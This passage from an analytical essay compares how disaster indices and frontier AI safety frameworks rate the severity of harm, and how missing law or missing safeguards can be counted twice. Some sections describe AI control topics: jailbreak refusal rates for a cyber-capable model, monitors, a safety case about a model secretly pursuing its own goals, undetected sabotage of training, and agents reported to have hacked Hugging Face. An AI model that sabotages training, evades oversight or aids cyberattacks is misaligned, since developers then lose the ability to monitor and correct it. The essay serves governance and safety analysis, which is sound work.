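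It also provides little support for counting missing law towards severity. The examples of a need for help all concern staff, money, equipment or surveillance. Suppose F had a good laboratory, but no official had the legal power to close the contaminated well that caused the outbreak. Foreign experts could not close it either. Asking whether F needed outside help would not reveal this lack of legal power, however many people kept drinking from the well.

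WHO has another scale, with three grades, for the support a country needs. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Glossary 5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise*, the grading covers the extent, complexity, urgency and duration of that support, and grade 1 means a modest need for a WHO response. People are unlikely to read a grade 3 emergency as a claim about how ill each patient is.

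### Irreversible harm and unrepaired harm

The fourth view depends on comparing harms that nobody can undo with harms that somebody could undo but has not. A death is irreversible under any law. The loss of $10,000 in Country B is unrepaired because B has no refund rule, while the same loss in Country A is mostly repaired within days. Many other harms lie between a death and a refundable loss.

| Harm | Can anyone undo it? | What a new law could do for this victim |
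|---|---|---|
| Death | No | Nothing, though it could support the family |
| Eye infection in its first days | Yes, with antibiotics | Guarantee treatment |
| Blindness after the infection went untreated | No | Pay for support and lost income |
| $10,000 taken by fraud | Yes, by paying it back | Require a refund |
| Intimate image that thousands of people have copied | Only in part | Require websites to remove the copies they can find |

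There are good reasons to count irreversibility towards severity. An irreversible injury lasts for the rest of the victim's life. Nobody can correct the mistake afterwards, so it is worth taking more care beforehand. Money also compensates poorly for the loss of an eye or a parent.

The argument from duration applies well to unrepaired losses. If the victim in B never gets the money back, the effect on the household budget is the same whether repayment was impossible or merely not required. A rater who considers a disability more severe because it is lifelong should treat lifelong debt the same way.

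The case for taking extra care before an irreversible harm applies only partly to harms that lack a legal remedy, because a later law can sometimes repair an old loss. British courts convicted hundreds of people who ran post offices, relying on accounts from a faulty computer system, Horizon. For years, most of them had no effective redress. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed many of these convictions at once, and the government has paid compensation. Someone who rated the convictions as irreversible in 2010 would have been wrong about the criminal records and much of the lost money. But some of those convicted had already died, and the law could not restore the homes or marriages that others had lost.

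The Horizon case also shows that a harm can become irreversible while the victims wait for repair. A rater could account for this by recording a deadline. If the victim in B will lose a flat unless the $10,000 is returned by June, the loss is repairable until June and only partly repairable after that.

The argument that money is a poor substitute hardly applies to fraud, because money is what the victim lost. A full refund restores it, though it does not undo the distress or the delay. A refund does, however, shift the loss to somebody else. When A's bank returns $9,000, the bank and perhaps its customers are $9,000 poorer unless the police recover the money. The refund reduces the harm to the victim but not the total the fraudsters took.

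Irreversible and unrepaired harms also call for different policies. The frauds in B cost $10 million a year. Its legislature could require faster takedowns, which might halve the number of frauds and save $5 million. It could also require banks to refund 90% of losses, which would return $9 million to victims even if the number of frauds stayed the same. If the fraudsters killed people instead of robbing them, only prevention would save anyone. A single high score for "cannot be repaired" would not show the legislature which kind of harm it faced.

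The case for counting irreversibility supports counting a financial loss until it is repaid. It does not support treating the loss as equivalent to a permanent injury, or raising the severity score because of a legal gap when victims get their money back anyway. A useful test is whether the victim would recover the money if the law changed tomorrow. If so, the rater should record the loss as unrepaired and state what would repair it.

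### Does severity become a verdict on the country?

Critics object that this view makes severity a judgement of the country where a harm happens. Many indicators in the complexity dimension of the INFORM Severity Index support this objection. Besides corruption, they include income inequality, gender inequality, the state of democracy and ethnic fractionalisation, which measures how far a population is divided into ethnic groups. These indicators describe the whole country, so they have the same values for a flood as for a war there. Some of the data has also been very old. In their review of the index, Poljanšek and colleagues found that the figures for the size of excluded ethnic groups dated from 2007, and proposed a newer source.

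A family whose house has flooded doesn't lose more because its country has many ethnic groups. If a bribery scandal in the capital worsens the country's corruption score, the flood's severity rating can rise slightly even though nothing more has happened to the family. Governments may also dispute their country's score or try to influence it, because they may want to look incapable to get foreign aid or capable to attract foreign investors.

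Supporters can reply that donors need to know about the country, because $1 million buys less help where officials steal supplies or hold up lorries. Some major donors do use the combined score. It makes up a third of another index, which the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund consults when choosing underfunded crises to support. But Sweden's aid agency, Sida, mainly uses the data on people's conditions. Estimates of how many people are in the worst levels go into six of the nine indicators it uses to divide its humanitarian budget. Sida also considers how far the aid system and the affected countries are already meeting people's needs. An agency can evidently consider both suffering and response without combining them in one severity score.

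A better reply is to replace the country-wide indicators with specific measures, such as the share of losses that fraud victims recover. The rating would then reflect what happened to the victims and would not be a general judgement of the state.

This would also remove an uncomfortable result about deaths. Nobody can repair a death in any country, so on this view's own reasoning, 100 earthquake deaths in well-prepared Country C are as severe as 100 in Country D, which has few rescuers. Yet INFORM's formula gives D's earthquake a higher score if D's complexity is higher, even when every other figure is the same. If a severity score counts weak capacity, it should count it for the people it still affects, such as those in D who are trapped under the rubble or have injuries a surgeon could treat.

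## How frontier AI thresholds treat missing safeguards and missing law

Developers of frontier AI models mostly plan for disasters that have not happened, so they can't check how many victims a hospital saved or a court compensated. Several publish policies that set out which dangers they will prepare for and what they must do before releasing a dangerous model. Under these policies, missing protection can require a developer to do more or allow it to do less, depending on whose protection is missing.

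### Floor, threshold and residual risk

Frontier AI policies usually have three stages, as in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI first sets a severity floor, which limits the policy to very large harms. It then describes capability thresholds, which are model abilities that would make such a harm meaningfully more likely. When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI adds safeguards and judges whether the residual risk, the risk left after those safeguards, is low enough.

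OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open up a new route with no ready precedent, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

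Astra was the first model to reach Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model. It had trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks, limited the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers, and added monitors that can stop unauthorised activity.

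None of these safeguards changed what OpenAI counts as severe harm, and Astra kept its Critical rating. Similarly, at the FDA, a better way of removing biscuits from shelves does not change the class of the recall. A missing safeguard does not change the severity either, but it can stop a release. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must also halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

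A weakness of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is that it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without specifying how small the remaining risk has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the framework isn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify the level of assurance. The Astra results illustrate the problem. When OpenAI tested whether the model could be tricked into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten tricks and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 59%. OpenAI's other safeguards should catch some of those attempts, but its announcement gives no figure for the risk that remains after all of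 them.

The framework is also due to change. In August 2026, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds when it rated Astra two weeks later.

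### How large a harm has to be

OpenAI has published two minimum thresholds. The lower one is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements such as California's SB 53 and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. When it published this document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

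Other developers avoid figures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in what Anthropic calls its plain meaning and leaves statutory thresholds to separate documents. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Google DeepMind has written that society should decide whether a harm is severe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and this one argued that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The external reviewers needed a definition of "severe harm" to test that claim, so they chose their own.

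| Source | What counts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident |
| Anthropic | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or fundamental destabilisation of global systems |
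| Google DeepMind, as its reviewers quote it | Incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" |
| The reviewers' own definition | Losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, from a single incident |

A cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage would therefore be well above OpenAI's lower floor and far below its higher one. If "severe" measured only damage, it would make no sense for the attack to be severe under one document but not the other. The difference makes more sense given the purpose of each floor, since the lower one comes from the law and the higher one is meant to focus OpenAI on the worst cases. OpenAI notes that its other safety measures deal with many harms below the higher floor.

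The voice-cloning frauds in Country B, at $10 million a year, are far below either floor. Losses would reach $200 billion only if 20,000 countries lost the same amount. Whether banks have to pay refunds doesn't affect how these frameworks treat a harm of this size.

Response capacity can still affect whether a larger harm reaches a floor, because the number of deaths depends partly on medical care. Suppose terrorists use a model's advice to poison 3,000 people and leave them all gravely ill. Forty would die in a city with excellent hospitals, and 600 in a city with poor ones. Both attacks reach the higher floor, which counts grave injuries, but only the second passes the Frontier Governance Framework's figure of 50 deaths, unless the first also caused $1 billion of losses. California's own threshold avoids this problem by including serious injuries. OpenAI's wording leaves room to include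 other severe harms, and excluding the first attack because of good medical care would be odd.

Leaving society to define severity has a practical drawback, because society hasn't settled on a number. DeepMind's safety case relied partly on the premise that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. Without an agreed minimum for severe harm, nobody can say whether a past accident disproves that premise. The external reviewers offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million. The Knight Capital loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion minimum, though they present it as a clear case of severe harm.

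The reviewers also borrowed a method from car safety that rates severity, exposure and controllability separately. They treated the harm as severe, thought exposure could be high if Google used the model across its products, and described controllability as uncertain because the model might get around oversight. Under this method, poor oversight makes a case more critical, so it needs stronger evidence of safety, but it doesn't change the severity rating.

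### OpenAI's five criteria

A large enough harm does not automatically get a place among OpenAI's tracked categories. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it says it based partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can test for abilities that closely track the potential for the harm.
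- Severe: a plausible scenario would reach the severity floor.
- Net new: nobody could have brought about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of around 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or it would be inevitable because there are no feasible measures to remedy it.

Severity and irremediability are separate criteria on OpenAI's list. In human-rights practice, a harm counts as more severe if nobody can undo it. Under OpenAI's criteria, irremediability only makes a harm more likely to be tracked, and only if the harm is not sudden, because a sudden harm meets the last criterion whether or not anyone can repair it.

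| | Feasible remedy | No feasible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm felt immediately | Meets the criterion | Meets the criterion |
| Harm that builds up slowly | Does not meet it | Meets the criterion |

A cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity would meet the criterion even if engineers could restore power within a week. Whether a harm can be remedied matters only for slow harms, which a law could often repair.

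Suppose AI agents steal $300 billion over six years by taking small sums from savers around the world. Suppose also that this risk is plausible, measurable and net new. Banks could return the money, but no law requires them to. Whether OpenAI should track the risk depends on whether repayment counts as "feasible" when no law requires it.

The framework does not define "feasible." If a remedy is feasible whenever a legislature could create it, the thefts do not meet the criterion. OpenAI could then leave the problem to legislators, and the savers would get nothing if the legislators did nothing. If a remedy is feasible only once it exists, the thefts meet the criterion until a refund law passes. OpenAI could stop tracking them the day the law took effect, even if every bank ignored it. One could also argue that the thefts qualify on either reading because each saver feels the loss immediately.

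The first reading creates a serious gap in preparation, because the developer gives less attention to a harm that a law could repair, even though that law is missing. The second reading avoids this, but it needs a test of whether the remedy works. A sensible test would estimate how much of their money victims are likely to recover within a year, given what banks and courts do now.

### Reversibility in the EU Code and at Anthropic

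The EU's Code of Practice gives reversibility a less decisive role. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025, and developers can sign it to help show that their most capable general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code lists characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic. One is that the effects would be difficult or impossible to reverse, including lasting changes that would take extraordinary effort or resources to undo. Another is speed, because a harm may happen faster than anyone can respond.

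A slow, repairable harm can therefore count as a systemic risk under the Code, though it fails OpenAI's fifth criterion. The Code's description also seems to concern how hard the harm is to repair, not whether the law requires repair. Returning stolen money to an identified saver takes an ordinary bank transfer, so the lack of a refund rule would not obviously make the theft hard to reverse. Restoring trust in an election after years of forged recordings would be much harder, whatever the law required.

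OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes all four of the Code's fixed risks. Its definition of systemic risk has no equivalent of "instantaneous or irremediable", and OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm when assessing residual risk.

Anthropic applies the concept of irreversibility mainly to sabotage by AI systems. It worries that a model used inside an AI company could interfere with the training of later models, or with the evidence about their safety, and so make a global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely. It adds that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that nobody noticed. Engineers who discover that a model has tampered with the training data can remove the changes and retrain the new model, but starting again may no longer be possible if they find out only after the new model has trained its own successors.

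Whether a company can reverse an act of tampering depends on how carefully it reviews its code. Good monitoring is therefore part of the safety argument, and Anthropic lists it among the likely measures. A rating of "irreversible" also needs a stated assumption about monitoring, just as a grade for an eye infection needs one about antibiotics.

### Harms that society has to solve

In its biological category, OpenAI counts weak protection outside the company as part of the danger. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. OpenAI explains that this could cause millions of deaths, "with few available societal safeguards". Weak coping capacity raises risk in INFORM's index in the same way. OpenAI also says it should contribute to efforts such as improved public policy and pandemic preparedness if a model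 reaches this threshold.

Those safeguards don't change the threshold. If every country built vaccine factories and stockpiled protective masks, an outbreak would probably kill fewer people, but the model could still help an expert create the pathogen. OpenAI would have to decide separately whether a better-prepared world justified a different threshold.

By contrast, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its 2025 framework partly because many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". Its first framework, from 2023, had tracked the danger that a model could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI said it was supporting laws in Florida and California on labelling the origin of AI content, and that it would continue to restrict political manipulation under its other policies. It also said that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, citing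 its definition of severe harm, but did not specify which criterion persuasion failed.

These decisions are consistent if society can deal with persuasion but has little defence against a new pathogen. But the societal solution a problem needs may not exist. A California law on labelling AI content does not protect a voter in a country without such a law, and groups that check for forged videos may not reach that voter either. If OpenAI leaves out a danger because governments should deal with it, the company ought to check whether they have.

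In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but argues that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". Under the first version of the framework, a model reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Mowshowitz doubts that any society could cope with such a model, even with advance warning. His objection is strong for models at that level, since they could also persuade the officials and journalists who would have to organise the response. It is weaker for ordinary political advertising, where OpenAI has little control over the campaigns that buy it or the rules they follow.

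OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation again, including influence operations and election interference. The document's purpose probably explains this better than any change in the danger, because manipulation is one of the Code's four fixed risks. OpenAI still calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing beforehand. Monitoring is at least something the company can do itself while governments decide how to act.

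Strict law can make a danger, such as nuclear weapons, both less likely and harder for a private company to measure. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list for further research, although it considers them capable of severe harm. It points out that would-be bomb makers face large physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material, and that much of the expertise is classified. It also says that legal controls and the resources required prevent anyone from studying the subject fully outside a classified setting. OpenAI's list of tracked dangers therefore omits a grave one partly because governments already control it closely, so the list is not a reliable ranking of severity.

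### When a rival has no safeguards

Suppose another developer releases a model as good at cyberattacks as Astra, with no monitoring and no training to refuse. The world is now more dangerous, and one might expect OpenAI to have to do more. Under the framework's clause on marginal risk, it may be allowed to do less. Marginal risk is the risk that one product adds to what already exists without it. OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in the area concerned if it meets all of these conditions:

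1. It rigorously confirms that another developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards.
2. It judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

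Less protection might be reasonable once a rival model without safeguards is available. Suppose 100 criminal groups want a model's help with a major cyberattack. With no rival model, two would get it under OpenAI's full safeguards and 50 would under weaker ones, so weakening the safeguards would help 48 more groups. If 90 groups used an unprotected rival model instead, weakening OpenAI's safeguards would help about five of the ten that couldn't access the rival.

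| | Groups helped, full safeguards at OpenAI | Groups helped, weaker safeguards at OpenAI | Added by weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival model | 2 | 50 | 48 |
| Unprotected rival model | About 90 | About 95 | About 5 |

The total danger has risen enormously, while the part that OpenAI's safeguards can prevent has fallen. Under this clause, weak protection elsewhere supports a case for less protection at OpenAI, whereas in INFORM's index weak protection raises the score and supports a case for more help. The clause affects only the final judgement of whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the severity of an attack and the model's Critical rating stay the same.

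In defense of the clause, OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected release could limit how far its own safeguards can reduce the risk. Safeguards can also burden legitimate users and developers. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computers against attack, and it estimates that its new monitoring during development uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. If nearly all attackers have moved to another model, a strict filter may mainly hinder legitimate users such as a hospital's security team. The fourth condition also prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer.

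But the result in this example depends heavily on the estimate of how many groups could use the rival's model. If only 40 could, weaker safeguards at OpenAI might help another 30. Criminals may also prefer OpenAI's product because it is faster or easier to use, or because they already have accounts. The developer that wants to relax its safeguards makes the estimate itself, and it has a commercial reason to believe that attackers would go elsewhere.

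The greater danger is that the baseline shifts with each adjustment. Suppose each one raises the overall risk by 4%, which OpenAI considers too small to be meaningful. After five adjustments, the risk is 22% higher, but the second condition doesn't require OpenAI to compare the fifth with the risk before the first. Other developers could do the same, each staying slightly safer than the weakest company. If that company then dropped another safeguard, all of them could weaken theirs too. The fourth condition is meant to avoid what OpenAI calls "a race to the bottom", but it would only guarantee that OpenAI was not the least safe developer.

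OpenAI has avoided this problem elsewhere in the same framework. It uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for judging whether a danger is net new and whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons. A rival's 2026 model doesn't raise that baseline. The marginal-risk clause could use a fixed date too. For instance, OpenAI could add up the effects of all its adjustments since 2025 and limit the total.

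Rivals also matter outside the clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's leaders, decides whether safeguards are sufficient for any release, it considers the baseline risk from other developers' models. The clause's four conditions do not clearly apply to that judgement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's shorter public summary, mentions the clause and its conditions but not this routine comparison. Because the panel has no numerical limit on residual risk to meet, an outsider would struggle to tell how much a rival's bad example had influenced a decision.

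### Promises that depend on other developers

Anthropic has gone further than adding a clause for exceptional cases. In its first policy, from 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed deployment only if a model was far enough below the capability thresholds or had the required safeguards. However, Anthropic added a footnote with an exception much like OpenAI's, saying it might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

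The third version, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4, in force since July, is the latest on a list that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December. There, Anthropic says it cannot commit to following all the recommendations alone because of a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on many developers, it argues, and if a careful one stopped while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

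This is the best published argument for taking rivals into account, but it can also be used against doing so. If careful developers lower their standards whenever others are careless, the least careful developer also sets the standard for safeguards. The argument also applies more strongly to pausing than to filters and monitoring. A company that pauses may fall behind and lose its influence, while one that keeps an effective filter loses some customers but can still do research.

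Anthropic's policy does limit the drift. The company commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do. It has also made commitments that take effect when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the industry-wide recommendations, so good behaviour by rivals can raise its obligations. OpenAI's clause has no equivalent, since it covers only a rival that does worse.

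Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some protections are much less valuable to society unless other developers adopt them too, and that its own adoption might depend on whether they did. Meta's framework of the same month based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and set no figure for deaths or losses. The word "uniquely" makes marginal risk part of the threshold, so what people can already do affects whether a model counts as dangerous, whereas in OpenAI's clause it affects only the safeguards.

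A law that bound every developer would remove much of the reason for these conditions, because a company could no longer point to a rival free to release the same model without safeguards. Anthropic says independent third parties would probably be the best judges of which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their rules, since a developer in a strict country could otherwise face a careless rival abroad.

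One part of Anthropic's recommendations calls for more security where governance is missing. Anthropic says that developers of certain very capable models would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, a level meant to stop most standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations. The exact requirement depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Two rival companies that both belong to such a regime don't have to treat each other as threats to their models' weights. If one leaves, the other needs better security, because a thief could run the stolen model without its developer's safeguards.

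## Whether counting a regulatory gap counts the same harm twice

A developer's estimate of a model's residual risk already includes the effect of its safeguards, so lowering the estimate again because the safeguards are good would count them twice. People who rate harms can make the same mistake in the other direction if they score losses that occurred because a law was missing and then add points for the missing law.

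A rater who grades only the harm to victims avoids counting a regulatory gap twice, because they don't score regulation separately. Disaster indices give weak capacity its own score, so they may count it twice if their other scores already reflect it. The risk is greatest for a rater who raises the severity rating itself when regulation is absent, because that rating often rests on losses that the gap has already increased.

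### Fifty times or a hundred

The table compares a year's losses to voice-cloning fraud in Country A, which has takedown and refund rules, and Country B, which has neither.

| | Country A | Country B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 200 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Net loss per victim | $1,000 | $10,000 | 10 |
| Total net loss | $200,000 | $10 million | 50 |
| Total after doubling B's figure for having no law | $200,000 | $20 million | 100 |

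If the two missing rules are the only difference between the countries, the ratio of 50 already includes everything their absence cost victims over the year. The fraud reaches 5 times as many people in B, and they lose 10 times as much on average because nobody pays them back. An agency that doubles the score of any harm that no law addresses would report a ratio of 100, as if victims in B had lost $20 million instead of $10 million.

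The mistake could change what a government does. Suppose B also loses $15 million a year to fake investment websites, which a law does cover. The doubling moves voice cloning from second place to first, although residents lose $5 million more to the websites. B's legislature might still be right to deal with voice cloning first if a new rule would save more money there, but to know that, it needs an estimate of the savings, which the doubled score doesn't provide.

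Doubling would be justified if the $10 million left something out. For example, half the victims might be too ashamed to report the fraud, or fraudsters might be moving to B because it has no rules, so that losses will double next year. The agency could then put the true loss, or next year's loss, at $20 million, and a critic could check that figure against a survey of victims or next year's bank records. If the agency doubled the figure only "because there is no law", there would be no such evidence to check it against.

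### When one gap raises both likelihood and severity

Many risk scores multiply likelihood by severity. Suppose B's fraud agency rates both from 1 to 5, and a harm rated 4 for likelihood is twice as probable as one rated 2.

| Situation | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With A's rules in force | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Without them, frauds twice as likely | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| The same, with severity also raised for lack of law | 4 | 4 | 16 |

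If the only effect of the gap is to make fraud twice as likely, the score should double from 6 to 12. Also raising severity from 3 to 4, which brings the score to 16, counts the gap twice. But 16 could be right, because without refunds some victims may fall behind on the rent or borrow at high interest, and a 4 may then describe the average victim's position better than a 3. The score alone doesn't show whether the agency counted the gap twice or judged that victims would be worse off.

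A rater can check whether a gap belongs in severity by considering only the people who fall for the fraud. Severity should rise if the average victim would be worse off without the law, but only likelihood should rise if the sole effect would be more victims. A gap can raise both factors if it affects each separately. The harm is counted twice when a rater adds a term for the gap to estimates that already reflect it.

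The same rule follows from a formula that Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, uses to evaluate AI systems:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance of harm, given a failure × average severity, given harm

Each factor applies only to the cases that remain after the previous one. Suppose an AI agent handles refunds for a shop and wrongly approves 2% of requests. With nothing to stop these payments, the shop loses an average of $300 on each, or $6 per request. The shop then blocks all refunds above $100. This stops half of the wrong payments, and because it stops the largest ones, the average loss on the rest falls to $60.

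| | Chance of a failure | Chance of harm, given a failure | Average loss, given harm | Expected loss per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2% | 100% | $300 | $6.00 |
| $100 limit | 2% | 50% | $60 | $0.60 |

The spending limit alone cuts the expected loss to a tenth by affecting two factors, and this involves no double counting. Removing the limit would raise the loss tenfold through the same two factors. An analyst who then added a penalty because the agent "has no spending limit" would be counting the missing limit twice.

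This works because dollars and percentages can be multiplied. Ratings from 1 to 5 are less suitable. The step from 3 to 4 may represent a slightly worse loss or a much worse one, so a score of 16 doesn't mean a third more harm than a score of 12. Srivastava rules out multiplying such ratings.

### Missing rules with overlapping effects

A rater can also count the same fraud twice by adding the separate effects of two missing rules. Suppose that a takedown rule alone would prevent 600 of country B's 1,000 frauds, and that a refund rule alone would prevent 500, because banks would stop more transfers. Together they would prevent 800, since either rule alone would stop some of the same frauds. An agency that added the two effects would attribute 1,100 frauds to the missing rules, which is more than the total number of frauds in B.

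Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, try to prevent both kinds of double counting in a formula for AI agents:

risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) / control effectiveness

The numerator includes anything that makes an attack more likely or its consequences worse, and the denominator includes anything that makes attacks harder or recovery faster. Control effectiveness is the chance of a catastrophe without the controls divided by the chance with them. In a warehouse robot example, the controls reduce that chance from about 77% to 51% over the period studied, so their effectiveness is about 1.5. Where controls overlap, Karim and colleagues require the analyst to model them together.

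A missing law could either raise the numerator of this formula, because attacks are more frequent without the law, or lower the denominator, because controls are weaker. If the gap doubles the number of attacks, either choice doubles the calculated risk, so an analyst who did both would quadruple it.

Karim and colleagues also add a governance penalty for time that a system spends in a degraded state when nobody can properly observe it. The penalty is easy to remove because it is kept outside the fraction. But poor monitoring can delay the discovery of a problem and so make a catastrophe more likely, in which case the fraction already includes part of its effect. The penalty is easier to justify if it covers something else, such as an auditor's inability to find out afterwards what happened.

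### Stating which safeguards a figure assumes

The simplest protection against double counting is to record which safeguards were in place when somebody estimated a figure. *Belief at Risk* (2026) calculates the residual risk of an AI agent in this way:

residual risk = (1 − κ) × risk without controls

Here κ is the share of the risk that controls remove. It is 0 when there are no meaningful controls and 0.8 when controls leave a fifth of the risk.

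If Country A would look like Country B without its rules, then those rules cut its losses by 98%, from $10 million to $200,000. The formula gives the right answer only if the analyst starts from the $10 million. An analyst who started from A's actual losses of $200,000 and took off another 98% would get $4,000, or $20 per victim.

| What the starting figure describes | Amount | Adjustment still needed | Result |
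|---|---|---|---|
| A without its two rules | $10 million | Subtract 98% for the rules | $200,000 |
| A as it is | $200,000 | None | $200,000 |
| B as it is | $10 million | None | $10 million |

A short label would prevent most of these errors. If B's agency publishes its figure as "net losses last year, with no takedown rule and no duty to refund", the next analyst will know that the figure already reflects the gap. Similarly, when a cost could appear under more than one heading, Srivastava suggests recording the amount once, where it is priced, and referring to that entry elsewhere. B's agency could write "no refund duty: see net losses" in a column on law, so that readers would learn about the gap and no one would add it to the total again.

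### Overlapping terms in CORTEX

Figures that pool many incidents are harder to label, because the incidents happened under different safeguards. In CORTEX, the layered score for AI failures, for example, Muhammad and colleagues rate the likelihood of each type of failure by how often it appears in the AI Incident Database. Those incidents happened under the safeguards in place at the time, so the count already reflects any that were missing. CORTEX then adds a residual-risk term, weighted at 15%, for missing or weak safeguards.

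The incident count describes an average system, and a particular chatbot may have worse safeguards than average. The extra term could correct for this, but it should then measure only the difference from the average and be zero for a typical system. In CORTEX it is always positive. A general-purpose assistant with basic controls gets 0.60, which adds 0.09 to a final score that runs from 0 to 1.

The EU AI Act can also enter the score more than once. Muhammad and colleagues give systems in the Act's high-risk category higher values on two terms, context sensitivity and governance. Suppose a rater moves a system from "limited risk" to "high risk" and raises both terms from 0.75 to 0.90. Each term has a weight of 15%, so the score rises by 0.045, twice as much as it would if the legal category counted once. The two terms are meant to describe different things, but a rater who takes both values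 from the same legal category has no separate information about each. A breach of regulation also puts a failure at the highest level of impact.

CORTEX adds its terms, so the other terms count even when the harm itself has almost no weight. Muhammad and colleagues rate the likelihood of feedback loop abuse, in which people manipulate a recommender system, at 0. It still scores 0.438, while the highest score in the same table is 0.770. All of its score comes from the terms for context, governance, technical exposure, environment and residual risk. If CORTEX multiplied its terms instead, the score would be 0.

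### Coping capacity and poverty in the INFORM audit

Disaster researchers have the most data on how far measures of government overlap with measures of harm, which is partly an empirical question. They usually report correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

Lagüera González and Smallenbroek calculated correlations for the 191 countries in the 2024 INFORM Risk Index. The last column of the table is the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation the two scores have in common.

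| Lack of coping capacity compared with | Correlation | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-economic vulnerability | 0.90 | 81% |
| Vulnerability as a whole | 0.77 | 59% |
| Hazard and exposure as a whole | 0.48 | 23% |
| Natural hazards | 0.15 | 2% |

The low figure for natural hazards is unsurprising, because earthquakes don't depend on who governs a country. A measure of institutions therefore adds information that a map of earthquakes and storms lacks. The two governance indicators, government effectiveness and corruption, show the same pattern. Combined, they have a correlation of 0.26 with natural hazards and 0.77 with socio-economic vulnerability.

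The overlap with poverty and deprivation is a bigger problem. Socio-economic vulnerability has a correlation of 0.81 with the vulnerability dimension it belongs to, and a higher one with lack of coping capacity. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek treat correlations above 0.95 as a sign of possible double counting, and none in the table is that high. But that limit detects only near-duplicates, since two scores could share four-fifths of their variation and still fall below it.

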